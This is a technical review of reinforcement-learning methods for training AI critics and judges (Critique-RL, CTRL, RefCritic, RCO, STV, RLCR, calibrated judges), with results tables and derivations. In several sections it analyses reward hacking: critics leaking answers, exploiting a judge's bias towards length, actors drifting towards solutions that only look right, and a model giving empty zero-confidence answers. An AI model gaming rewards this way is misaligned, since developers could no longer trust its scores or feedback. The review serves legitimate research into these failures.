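### Repairs and damage after training

Xi and colleagues also tested the critics with a checker that identifies the wrong answers, so the critic only has to write useful feedback. If the actor keeps every answer the checker marks right, the rise in accuracy comes entirely from repairing wrong answers. The table gives the resulting repair rates, calculated here from the published accuracies. The last column shows how many points Critique-RL's final accuracy falls when the critic has to find the wrong answers itself.

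| Model size and test set | Wrong answers repaired: imitation | Wrong answers repaired: CTRL | Wrong answers repaired: Critique-RL | Critique-RL's loss without the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, MATH | 18% | 21% | 26% | 4.7 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 13% | 18% | 37% | 2.8 |
| 7B, MATH | 18% | 22% | 32% | 4.7 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 20% | 30% | 61% | 2.7 |

Critique-RL's feedback leads to more corrected answers than other critics' feedback even when every critic is given which answers are wrong, so better verdicts explain only part of its advantage. Xi and colleagues conclude that learning to tell right answers from wrong ones helps a critic give useful feedback, which makes sense because finding an error is often the first step in fixing it.

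The last column combines two kinds of error, right answers changed to wrong ones and wrong answers left uncorrected. On AQuA, the 7B critic loses 12.6 points without the checker, but this overstates the harm from bad verdicts. The questions have five options, so an actor that learns its first choice was wrong has a one-in-four chance of guessing the right answer from the rest.

Xi and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade 600 critiques that had led to a successful repair. By its grading, 96.2% gave the right verdict and 93.3% were of high quality. These figures are weak evidence of the quality of the critic's typical feedback, because the sample excludes every critique that failed to help or made a correct answer wrong.

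A critic could also earn the revision reward by solving the problem itself and putting the answer in its feedback, which would improve the actor's score without explaining the error. This is unlikely to account for the whole gain on MATH, because a 7B model trained directly to answer the questions got only 49.8% right, while the actor reached 58.4% with the critic. But a critic that supplied an answer only when it was confident could do better than 49.8%, and none of the reported tests measures how often the critic supplied answers.

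### Unseen tasks and other actors

Xi and colleagues tested the critics on two question sets that were not used in training. SVAMP contains simple word problems similar to those in GSM8K, and TheoremQA contains questions that require theorems from mathematics, science and finance.

| Model size | Test set | No critic | Imitation | CTRL | Critique-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | SVAMP | 70.7 | 74.7 | 76.0 | 78.3 |
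| 3B | TheoremQA | 15.1 | 15.3 | 15.8 | 16.8 |
| 7B | SVAMP | 80.3 | 83.0 | 85.1 | 89.7 |
| 7B | TheoremQA | 19.4 | 20.5 | 21.1 | 21.4 |

The gains carry over well to SVAMP, whose questions are similar to the training questions. On TheoremQA, the leads over CTRL are 1.0 and 0.3 points, or about eight and two questions out of 800, which could easily be due to chance.

The 7B critic also worked with actors it had not trained with, including a reasoning model and a model ten times its size. Xi and colleagues trained another critic for harder science and competition questions. They emphasise large gains in the percentage of correct verdicts. For comparison, the table adds the scores a critic would get by approving every answer (the actor's accuracy) or by rejecting every answer (the actor's error rate).

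| Actor | Test set | Approve everything | Reject everything | Imitation critic | Critique-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | MATH-500 | 84.6 | 15.4 | 83.4 | 93.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | TheoremQA | 21.6 | 78.4 | 24.4 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MATH-500 | 79.1 | 20.9 | 80.2 | 89.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | TheoremQA | 21.4 | 78.6 | 23.0 | 46.6 |
| General-Reasoner 7B | GPQA-Diamond | 34.3 | 65.7 | 41.2 | 51.5 |
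| General-Reasoner 7B | AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 88.0 | 22.7 | 53.4 |
| General-Reasoner 7B | AIME 2025 | 6.7 | 93.3 | 6.7 | 30.1 |

On MATH-500, Critique-RL's critic is far more accurate than it would be if it approved everything or rejected everything, even when it judges the much larger 72B model. On the harder tests, the imitation critic appears, from its scores, to approve nearly everything. Critique-RL's critic rejects many more wrong answers, but it would still be correct more often if it rejected everything. On AIME 2025, 93.3% of the answers are wrong and only 30.1% of its verdicts are correct, so it accepts at least two thirds of the wrong answers even if every correct verdict was a rejection.

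Better verdicts also did little to improve the actor's accuracy on TheoremQA. The DeepSeek actor's accuracy rose from 21.6% to 29.8% with the imitation critic, which could barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and to 30.4% with Critique-RL. Most of that gain must have come from something other than correct verdicts, perhaps from a second attempt. Having the actor revise its answers without any critique would help to show how much the second attempt contributed, but Xi and colleagues report no such test for this actor.

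### Improvement without an answer key

Summaries have no answer key, so Xi and colleagues used a reward model, a separate model that scores text, to extend the method to news articles. The reward model scores the summary before and after revision on a scale of 1 to 10. The critic also predicts the score of the first summary, and its verdict reward is

max(0, 1 − |critic's score − reward model's score| / δ),

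where δ is the largest error that still earns anything. The second stage adds the score of the revised summary.

Training reduced the critic's average error from 2.77 points to 0.98. Xi and colleagues report the gain from revision on the reward model's original scale, where it rose from 0.25 to 1.12. These results show that the critic learned to predict and raise the reward model's scores, but not that readers would prefer the revised summaries, because the same reward model provided both the training reward and the test scores. If that model scores longer summaries higher, a critic could increase its revision reward by always recommending more detail.

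## CTRL, RefCritic, RCO and STV: how improvement is measured and credited

A reward for improvement depends not only on the critic but also on the actor that writes the revision and the judge that decides whether it is better. If the judge is biased, the critic learns to exploit that bias. If the actor would have improved on a second attempt without the critique, the critic gets credit for an improvement it didn't cause.

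CTRL, from *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, rewards a critic of computer programs when the revised program passes its tests. In mathematics, *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) rewards correct verdicts as well as successful revisions. For tasks that may have no answer key, *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces RCO, which has a judge compare the revision with the original. Self-Trained Verification (STV), from *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026), is designed for repeated rounds of revision and doesn't reward improvement.

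| System | Reward | Who judges the revision | Who revises during training | Revisions per critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 1 if the revision passes every test, otherwise 0 | Unit tests | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 1 |
| RefCritic | 1 for a correct verdict, plus the share of correct revisions if the critic rightly rejected the answer | Answer key | The 14B model the critic started from | 8 |
| RCO | Average preference for the revision over the original | Qwen2.5 72B | Four Llama models | 5, each judged in both orders |
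| STV | 1 for a correct verdict; feedback learned by imitation | Nobody | Nobody | 0 |

### Tests and answer keys

CTRL uses the same loop as Critique-RL, with a fixed actor that writes and revises programs. The critic first learns to imitate critiques written with knowledge of the test results, then trains with GRPO on groups of eight critiques of the same program. The table gives results on CodeContests, a set of 165 competition problems, as percentages of all programs.

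| Critic | Pass after one revision | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Untrained, shown the test results | 11.8 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Imitation only | 8.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| CTRL | 11.8 | 4.7 | 0.9 |

The trained critic, which never sees the test results, helps as much as an untrained critic that does. Averaged over five runs, reinforcement learning added 3.4 points, or between five and six problems, to what imitation achieved. Nearly two thirds of that gain came from breaking fewer programs that already worked.

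Imitation learning raised the F1 score of the critic's verdicts, averaged over correct and incorrect programs, from 61.2 to 68.6, but it did not raise the pass rate. Reinforcement learning then raised the pass rate, while F1 rose only to 69.1. Rewarding improvement alone thus made the critic's feedback more useful but its verdicts barely more accurate, which is consistent with the Critique-RL results.

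Tang and colleagues found the same gap after imitation. On AIME 2025, imitation raised the accuracy of a Qwen2.5 14B critic's verdicts from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the actor's accuracy after revision only from 14.5% to 15.0%. (The verdicts are less impressive than they seem, because about 86% of the answers were wrong and a critic that rejected everything would have scored higher.)

RefCritic's reward is

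verdict reward + λ × (share of the eight revisions that are correct),

where the second term counts only if the answer was wrong and the critic rejected it. Eight critiques with eight revisions each make 64 revisions per answer. To save computing time, Tang and colleagues trained with λ = 0 for 600 steps and then with λ = 1 for another 300. They also continued training a critic with λ = 0, so that the effect of the revision term could be isolated. The table gives the Qwen actor's accuracy after one round of revision, in percent.

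| Training after imitation | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Verdict reward | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
| Verdict reward, continued | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Verdict reward, then both rewards | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

The revision term adds 1.3 to 2.1 points over more training on verdicts. The verdict reward alone accounts for about three quarters or more of RefCritic's total gain over imitation. The evidence for the revision term is even weaker with the second actor, a 14B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, where the second stage changed accuracy by +1.2, −0.7 and −0.1 points on the same three tests, despite the extra training.

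The revision term also gives the critic an incentive to reject too many answers. Let q be the critic's probability that an answer is right, and r the critic's estimate of the share of revisions that would succeed if the answer is wrong. With λ = 1, the average reward is (1 − q)(1 + r) for rejecting and q for accepting, so rejecting has the higher reward whenever q is below (1 + r)/(2 + r). If r is 30%, this threshold is 57%, compared with 50% without the revision term. This mild bias towards rejecting is the opposite of the bias towards accepting in OPV and in OmniVerifier-M1's multiplied reward.

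### RCO: a judge in place of an answer key

RCO covers dialogue, summaries, question answering, mathematics and code. The actor writes five revisions for each critique, and a judge, Qwen2.5 72B, compares each revision with the original twice, once in each order. Each comparison scores 1 if the judge picks the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it picks the original. The critique's reward, which Yu and colleagues call critique utility, is the average of these ten scores.

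The critic doesn't write new critiques as it trains. Yu and colleagues collect four critiques of each response beforehand and minimise, for each of them,

[log(p_new / p_old) + log Z − utility/β]².

Here p_old is the critique's probability under the starting critic, and p_new is its probability under the critic in training. Z is the average of exp(utility/β) over the four critiques, and β is 0.1. The loss is zero when training has multiplied the critique's probability by exp(utility/β)/Z, so critiques with above-average utility generally become more likely.

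As a baseline, which they call DPCO, Yu and colleagues trained the same critics by DPO on the judge's preferences between the critiques themselves. GPT-4 then compared the revisions with the originals. With a Llama 3 8B critic, revisions scored 84.3 out of 100 after RCO, 72.9 after DPCO and 75.8 without training. RCO was ahead with all five starting critics, beating DPCO by 4.6 to 11.4 points.

A critique that people prefer doesn't necessarily lead to a better revision. In a human evaluation of 200 responses, annotators preferred RCO's critiques to those of an untrained Llama 3 70B by a margin of 50.5 percentage points, and to DPCO's by only 8.5. When they compared the resulting revisions, RCO's margin was 19.5 points over Llama and 20.5 over DPCO. This supports scoring critiques by their revisions.

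Like Critique-RL's reward for summaries, RCO's could teach a critic to ask for longer, more detailed revisions if the judge favours length. The judge has instructions to ignore length, but for dialogue and question answering the same instructions list "depth" and "level of detail" as things to consider. GPT-4 received these instructions too, so the test would not reveal a preference for length that both judges share.

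Yu and colleagues don't compare the lengths of revisions and originals, so there is no direct evidence that RCO critics learned this. Some results are suspicious, though. In question answering, revisions scored between 88 and 96 with the five RCO critics, yet on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with definite answers, only one of the five beat revision without a critique. But the two results come from different questions, and longer answers can't explain RCO's gains in mathematics and code, where Yu and colleagues checked revisions against answer keys and tests. Comparing only revisions about as long as the original would settle the matter for the other tasks.

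With one exception, the choice of training judge made little difference. Yu and colleagues tried six judges, including the untrained critic itself, and training with five of them gave scores between 82.6 and 84.7. Training with PairRM, which is right on only 54.2% of pairs in RewardBench, gave a score of 77.5.

### STV: imitating a verifier that has seen the solution

Despite its purpose, STV doesn't sample any revisions while training the verifier. Its loss has two parts. In the first, the verifier judges a solution, and training moves its output probabilities towards those of a teacher. The teacher is the same model with the reference solution added to its prompt, which makes errors easier to find. The second is the binary correctness reward for the verdict. Wu and Raghunathan mention training a verifier directly on the improvement that follows as possible future work.

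Wu and Raghunathan tested the verifiers on two groups of about 150 mathematics problems. Qwen3 8B, the actor, solves the "Hard" problems less than 20% of the time and never solved the "Hardest" ones in 32 attempts. In the tests, the actor revised its solution until the verifier accepted it, for up to 20 rounds. On the Hard problems, final accuracy was 20.6% with an untrained verifier and 27.4% with STV. Training on the verdict reward alone helped only a little, and imitating the teacher's written judgements didn't help. Adding a meta-verifier's grades to the reward didn't help either, although they had to use GPT-5.2 in place of DeepSeek's own meta-verifier.

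Their first diagnostic compares the verifier's scores with the actor's real accuracy after each round. With an untrained verifier, the scores rose from round to round while accuracy stagnated. They treat this as a form of reward hacking, in which the actor drifts towards solutions that only look right.

Repetition could produce much of this effect without any such drift. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 10% of wrong solutions in each round, independently. If the actor never solves a problem, the verifier still has an 88% chance of accepting a wrong solution within 20 rounds, so an error rate that seems tolerable for a single judgement is far too high for a long loop.

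STV reduced the problem. When both verifiers had accepted the same share of solutions, the proportion of accepted solutions that were correct was three to five times higher with STV than with the untrained verifier. That proportion also rose over successive rounds with STV, but not with the other.

### Second attempts

An actor can ignore the critique, solve the problem again and happen to succeed. Of the four papers, only RCO also had the actors revise without a critique. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five actors, for a Llama 3 8B critic.

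| Condition | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 42.1 | 17.1 |
| Revision without a critique | 54.4 | 22.9 |
| Revision with the untrained critic | 58.1 | 25.4 |
| Revision with the RCO critic | 71.0 | 32.3 |

On GSM8K, revisions made with the RCO critic were 28.9 points more accurate than the first answers. Revising without a critique accounted for 12.4 of those points, adding an untrained critic for 3.7, and training the critic for 12.9. Comparing these revisions only with the first answers would therefore credit the trained critic with more than twice what its training added. GPT-4's preference scores, where 50 means no preference, have the same weakness. Revisions made without a critique scored 72.6 and those made with the RCO critic scored 84.3, so about two thirds of the gain over 50 required no critic.

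A critic's verdict also determines whether the actor tries again. More accurate verdicts lead to more second attempts at wrong answers and fewer at right ones, which can raise accuracy even if the feedback is useless. Wu and Raghunathan's second diagnostic removes this effect by replacing every verdict with the correct one. In the baseline, the actor receives only the message "Your solution appears to be incorrect."

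On the Hard problems, feedback from the untrained verifier raised final accuracy by 5.2 points over this baseline, and STV's feedback added a further 3.2. The feedback therefore contributes something beyond the verdict, but the untrained verifier already provided more than 60% of that gain. Wu and Raghunathan report significance tests for their main results but not for the 3.2 points. With imperfect verdicts, STV's total advantage over the untrained verifier was 6.8 points. The two experiments aren't additive, but they suggest that better verdicts account for a good part of STV's gain.

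The published examples of STV's feedback support the same conclusion. The verifier correctly rejects all seven solutions, but its explanations are often vague. In one, it rejects an elapsed time of 140 hours and then gives 140 hours as the correct figure.

Wu and Raghunathan also compared revision with resampling, in which the actor writes fresh solutions and the verifier picks one. With the same number of attempts, revision did better for the ordinary actor, but resampling did better for an actor that had first trained extensively on answering alone. They explain that this second actor never learned to use feedback, so it gains little from a critique.

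The actor can learn to use feedback by being trained inside the loop and rewarded for a correct final answer. This raised first-attempt accuracy, averaged over the two groups of problems, from 23.7% to 31.2%. Accuracy reached 29.8% when the actor served as its own untrained verifier, so most of the gain didn't need STV. STV made a larger difference after 20 rounds, when accuracy was 43.3% with it and 39.4% without it.

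CTRL has no baseline of this kind, and there are signs that its critic encourages fresh starts. Revised programs resembled the originals less after CTRL's critiques (average similarity 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1) than after the model's critiques of its own work (0.48). CTRL interprets this as the critic's willingness to recommend major changes. But the critic's imitation data for programs that failed every test came from a prompt that recommended asking for a complete restart. Comparing the critic with an untrained one controls for the effect of a second attempt only if both critics object equally often.

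RefCritic has no such baseline either, but its results after imitation provide a rough substitute. The critic's verdicts were 80.6% correct and only about 14% of the answers were right, so it must have correctly rejected at least 66% of all answers. The actor therefore retried most of the problems it had failed, but its accuracy barely rose. So second attempts with poor feedback achieve very little for this actor on AIME 2025, and the later gains probably needed better critiques.

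### Critics that give away the answer

As in Critique-RL, a critic can earn a reward for improvement by supplying its own solution. Suppose the actor repairs 30% of its wrong answers when the critic names the fault, and the critic can solve 40% of the problems the actor got wrong. If the actor copies any answer it is given, the critic gets more reward by writing out its own. No reward based on the revision can distinguish a repaired answer from a copied one, because the revised answer is the same.

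This may not matter to a developer who only wants correct answers. But a critic that works this way is useless on problems it can't solve, and its critiques don't help a person who wants to know what was wrong.

The CTRL prompt forbids direct solutions, and RefCritic's prompt includes the instruction "Do not expose any answer!" RefCritic also removed critiques that risked revealing the solution from its imitation data, citing leaked answers as a known problem with critics. These controls act before reinforcement learning begins. After that, the reward favours whatever helps the actor, and neither paper's reward penalises a critic for revealing the solution. RCO's prompts for its Llama critics contain no rule against doing so.

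The line between advice and a solution is also unclear. One published CTRL critique, for a problem about numbers arranged in a circle, suggests a particular data structure and explains in four steps how to use it, which amounts to giving the algorithm without the code. Another recommends replacing a fast method with nested loops over every substring. Advice like that might help explain why 16.6% of programs on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, ran out of time after CTRL's critiques, compared with 10.5% of first attempts.

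STV has a different risk. Its teacher is given the solution and may reveal it in the feedback that the verifier learns to imitate. The verifier isn't given the solution, so it can't copy the answer, though it could learn to guess one. None of the seven published examples states the correct answer.

The small verifiers in the same experiments provide better evidence. A 4B verifier trained with STV raised the 8B actor's accuracy on the Hard problems to 26.4%, only a point lower than with the 8B verifier. A model half the actor's size probably can't solve many problems that the actor usually fails, so it is unlikely to help mainly by supplying answers.

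None of the four papers tests whether critiques leak answers. The simplest test would be to count how often a critique contains the correct final answer, before and after reinforcement learning. Developers could also delete any answers or code from the critiques and measure how much of the improvement remains.

### Lucky revisions

The same critique can lead to a good revision on one attempt and a bad one on the next, so a single revision is a noisy measure of the critique's quality. Suppose one critique leads to a correct revision 50% of the time and another 30%. The table shows how often the rewards rank the first critique higher.

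| Revisions per critique | Better critique scores higher | Tie | Worse critique scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 50% | 15% |
| 8 | 72% | 14% | 14% |

CTRL scores each critique on a single revision. If only one of the eight critiques in a group is followed by a passing program, that critique gets an advantage of +2.65, whether it was good or the actor was lucky. CTRL acknowledges this problem. It first tried PPO, which trains a second network to predict the reward, but that network's predictions were unstable, so CTRL switched to GRPO.

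Luck does not bias the reward toward any particular kind of critique, so it slows learning without pushing it in a wrong direction. With the same amount of computing, judging eight times as many critiques by one revision each might work as well as judging each critique by eight revisions, but neither CTRL nor RefCritic tests this.

RCO averages a critique's utility over five revisions, but with β at 0.1, the remaining chance variation can still have a large effect. If the judge prefers one more of the five revisions in both orders, utility rises by 0.2, which multiplies the critique's target probability relative to other critiques of the same response by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. Even so, Yu and colleagues found that performance fell only slightly when they used as few as one revision or as few as two critiques. RCO outperformed DPCO in every version.

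### Critics that suit one actor

A critic trained with one actor may learn advice that helps only that actor, such as reminders about mistakes it often makes. Developers have to pair the critic with a different actor to check for this.

CTRL's results with GPT-4o as the actor are mixed. On CodeContests, GPT-4o passed 20.6% of problems alone, 20.2% after the untrained critic's feedback and 23.0% after CTRL's. On LiveCodeBench, it passed 35.4% after the untrained critic's feedback and 33.4% after CTRL's. The LiveCodeBench percentages are consistent with a test set of 112 problems, so the two-point loss is about two problems and could be chance. The CodeContests gain over the untrained critic is also small, at 2.8 points, or between four and five problems. With five rounds of revision, this gain grew to 5.9 points, which is better evidence that the critic helps a stronger actor.

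RCO passed a clearer test, in which Yu and colleagues trained the critics with four actors and held out a fifth, Llama 3 70B, for evaluation. Without a critique, this actor's revisions scored 87.5 in GPT-4's comparisons. All five untrained critics lowered the score, to between 71.4 and 82.9, while the RCO critics raised it to between 89.1 and 93.6. A strong actor can therefore do worse with an untrained critic than with none. However, the fifth actor is from the same model family as the other four, so advice that suits Llama models in general would also pass this test.

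Tang and colleagues tried RefCritic on stronger models, but only to discard answers before a majority vote. With 32 answers per problem, this raised the accuracy of QwQ, a 32B reasoning model, by 1.5 points on AIME 2025. The gain shows that RefCritic's verdicts can help filter another model's answers, but QwQ never read the feedback. Wu and Raghunathan used only three versions of Qwen3 8B as actors, so they did not test whether STV's feedback would help a different model.

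## Calibrated Decision Rewards and AdaGuard: scoring confidence and weighting errors

Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 0.8 to a response being correct. Under the binary correctness reward, its expected reward is 0.8 for accepting the response and 0.2 for rejecting it, so it learns to accept. The reward doesn't depend on the judge's stated confidence, so training does nothing to keep that confidence accurate.

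A judge is calibrated if about 80% of the responses to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 are correct, and likewise for other probabilities. The Brier score is the squared difference between the assigned probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, so lower scores are better. If 80% of responses are correct, a judge that assigns 0.8 to each has an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, and one that assigns 1.0 to each has an average of 0.20.

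In general, if the true probability is p and the judge states q, the average Brier score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The judge controls only the first term, which is zero when q equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The unsquared distance that DeepSeekMath-V2 uses for proof scores is not proper, because it would favour stating 1.0 in this example.

The Brier score punishes small exaggerations very lightly, since a stated probability that is off by 0.1 costs only 0.01 on average.

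### RLCR: correctness minus the Brier score

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model answers a question, writes an analysis of what might be wrong with its answer, and states its confidence q. Its reward is

correctness − (q − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 or 0. A correct answer earns 1 with full confidence and 0.75 with a confidence of 0.5. A wrong answer earns −1 with full confidence, −0.25 with a confidence of 0.5, and 0 with none.

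RLCR trains models to judge their own answers rather than another model's. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B either on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, or on mathematics problems. Their main measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, they sort answers into ten groups by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

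The table compares RLCR with the binary reward. The separate classifier is a second 7B model trained to predict whether the binary-trained model's answers were right. The table shows results for the better of two such classifiers.

| Trained on | Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Accuracy on other tasks (%) | ECE on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Untrained | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
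| HotpotQA | Binary reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Binary reward, separate classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Untrained | 56.1 | 0.39 | 47.8 | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | Binary reward | 72.9 | 0.26 | 52.5 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | Binary reward, separate classifier | 72.9 | 0.10 | 52.5 | 0.27 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7 | 0.10 | 50.9 | 0.25 |

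On the training task, RLCR improved calibration a lot with almost no loss of accuracy. The binary-trained model stated a confidence above 0.9 for nearly every HotpotQA answer, but it hadn't been trained to state its confidence, so the classifier is the fairer comparison. RLCR's lead over the classifier is small, and on mathematics the classifier was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The classifier gave a random right answer more confidence than a random wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 67% for RLCR. RLCR's practical advantage is that it doesn't need a second model.

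Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Asking the binary-trained model to analyse its uncertainty only lowered its error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without the analysis. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning.

### Whether being predictably wrong can pay

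A wrong answer stated with zero confidence gets a perfect Brier score, so a model could earn the calibration part of the reward without trying to answer correctly. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it wrote empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

They prove that adding the correctness reward removes this incentive. An answer with probability p of being right, stated honestly, earns on average

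p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises with p, so the model always does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. But the incentive to try is weak on hard questions. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average, compared with 0.10 under the binary reward and 0 for giving up.

The proof also requires that the Brier score have no more weight than correctness. With a larger weight, giving up would sometimes earn a higher reward than an honest attempt. At twice the weight, for example, the average reward would be 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below one half.

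The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, is unsafe at any weight because its penalties have no upper limit. With equal weights, giving up has a higher expected reward than answering whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right (calculated here). Damani and colleagues tested this on a guessing task in which the model could decline to answer. The model trained with the logarithmic score almost always declined and had zero accuracy, compared with 34.4% for the Brier score. But on HotpotQA the logarithmic score did not cause a collapse, and accuracy was 59.5%.

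A judge has less room for this trick than a model answering questions. With only two possible verdicts, picking one that is certain to be wrong requires identifying the right one. Calling a response "incorrect" with confidence 0.2 implies the same probability of correctness as calling it "correct" with confidence 0.8, and gets the same Brier score. The judge could still write an invalid verdict with zero confidence, but a format penalty would prevent that. If the judge outputs only the probability that the response is correct, developers can train it on the Brier score alone, because its output doesn't affect whether the response is correct.

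### How GRPO can undo the incentive

GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a bigger danger for a judge trained this way. Suppose the judge assigns a probability of about 0.8, with small variations, to every response of a certain kind, and 80% of those responses are correct. Raising the probability by 0.01 improves the Brier score by about 0.004 for a correct response and worsens it by about 0.016 for an incorrect one. Correct responses are four times as common, so the two effects cancel and the judge stays at 0.8.

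But all the judgements in a group concern the same response, so they have the same outcome. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the pushes from every group the same size, so there are now four pushes up for each equally strong push down. Training therefore drives the stated probability towards 1, making the judge certain of whichever verdict it leans towards.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* does not include this calculation, but Damani and colleagues did leave out the division because they thought this might help with extreme miscalibration. The effect would be weaker in their experiments, since a group of answers to one question can include both right and wrong ones.

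### Calibrated Decision Rewards

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) obtained calibrated probabilities without training the judge with reinforcement learning. Their judge, FxAI-DM, reads a problem and a response without generating any text. A trained output layer on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model converts the model's internal state into the probabilities that the final answer is correct and incorrect. The company FuturixAI had trained this layer to make decisions in general, not to supply rewards.

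The judge answers twice, with the options in both orders, and averages the two probabilities. A final step corrects the average p:

log-odds of the reward = a × (log-odds of p) + b.

Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a and b to 1,024 labelled answers to MATH problems, written by four other models, then kept both values fixed. The fitted values, a = 1.04 and b = −0.56, turn a probability of 0.80 into 0.71. The abstract mentions "about a hundred labels", which was enough in tests on fixed data, but the judge used for training was calibrated with all 1,024.

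A judge of this kind doesn't need reinforcement learning. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) argue in *Narrow Decision Models* that when the labels are known, training directly on a proper scoring rule leads to the same optimum with less noise. Reinforcement learning becomes useful when the judge writes its reasoning before stating a probability, because the training signal then has to reach the sampled text.

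#### Calibration while the policy changes

A judge calibrated on some models' answers may be badly calibrated on another model's, especially if that model is learning from the judge's scores. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3 1.7B on 5,584 MATH problems with the judge's probability as the reward, and checked all 25,600 answers against a key withheld from the judge. For comparison, they trained another copy with a softmax judge. This is the Qwen model underlying the first judge, with the same prompt and calibration procedure, but its probabilities are based on those it assigns to each option letter as the next token.

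| Measure during training | FxAI-DM | Softmax judge |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Right answer scored above wrong one | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Average reward minus accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |

FxAI-DM slightly underestimated the policy's accuracy throughout these 100 steps. There is no sign that the policy was learning to fool the judge, which would have raised the average reward above the policy's accuracy.

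Much of the remaining calibration error is this steady underestimate, which should do little harm in training. The method subtracts the group's mean reward, so an error shared by all answers to a problem cancels out. A judge's scores can therefore work well as a training reward even if they are uncalibrated, provided right answers score well above wrong ones.

#### The policy it trained

The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 after training with different rewards.

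| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2 |
| Random | 72.8 |
| Softmax judge | 75.5 |
| FxAI-DM | 76.8 |
| Answer key | 76.9 |

Rewards from the judge worked about as well as rewards from the answer key, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −1.8 to +1.5 points. The random reward barely helped, so the gain came from what the judge rewarded and not from training itself. But the judge is about 16 times the size of the policy, and Agnihotri and Kapoor acknowledge that much of the benefit may come from a weak model learning from a strong one. They also trained with each reward only once.

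These results do not show that calibration caused FxAI-DM's lead over the softmax judge. The lead is 1.3 points, with an interval of −0.5 to +3.1, and FxAI-DM was also better at ranking answers. Nobody trained a policy using FxAI-DM without its final correction. Leaving the correction out might have made little difference to the policy, because it never changes the order of two answers.

In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so the answer key gives no signal, but a probability still separates the answers slightly. Finer scores seem to help somewhat in general. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), judges that rated responses from 0 to 10 produced fewer ties than judges that answered true or false, and trained the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce a result at least that good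 23% of the time.

#### Where the calibration failed

Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained on only the 1,758 problems that the untrained policy solved in at most three of eight attempts. The judge became overconfident, stating an average confidence of 0.28 when 17% of the answers were right. It gave a probability above 0.5 to 65% of the right answers and 9% to 10% of the wrong ones. Because most answers were wrong, about four in ten of those it rated above 0.5 were also wrong (calculated here).

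They attribute this to fitting the correction on answers of mixed difficulty, and a simple calculation supports that explanation. In that set, 36% of the answers were right. If the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones equally well when only 17% are right, a stated confidence of 0.80 should fall to 0.59. The explanation also fits the underestimate on the full set, where the policy solved 69% of the problems at least half the time.

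Because many groups on these problems contain only wrong answers, the reward also included partial credit. The judge estimated which step contained the first error, and an answer judged wrong earned up to half a point, based on the share of its steps before that error. The policy reached 74.1% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% for a policy trained with the answer key. Accuracy rose to 75.7% when the answer key decided which answers were right and wrong answers still earned partial credit. None of these differences is statistically significant.

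### When one error costs more than the other

Calibration matters more when someone has to act on the judge's output. Suppose a false accept has a loss of 3 and a false reject has a loss of 1. If a response has probability p of being correct, accepting it has an expected loss of 3(1 − p) and rejecting it has an expected loss of p, so accepting has the lower expected loss only when p is above 0.75. In general, if the loss from a false accept is r times the loss from a false reject, the threshold is r/(1 + r).

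A developer can make false accepts count more than false rejects by subtracting three points from the reward for each false accept and one for each false reject. But a judge trained this way learns to accept a response only when its estimated probability of being correct is above 0.75, and it outputs only the verdict. A user who mainly wants to avoid discarding good responses, and so needs a threshold of 0.25, would have to train another judge. A calibrated judge can serve both users because it outputs the probability, and each user can choose a threshold after training.

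For a pointwise judge, standard GRPO would also cancel the unequal penalties, just as it cancels a larger reward for the rarer kind of response.

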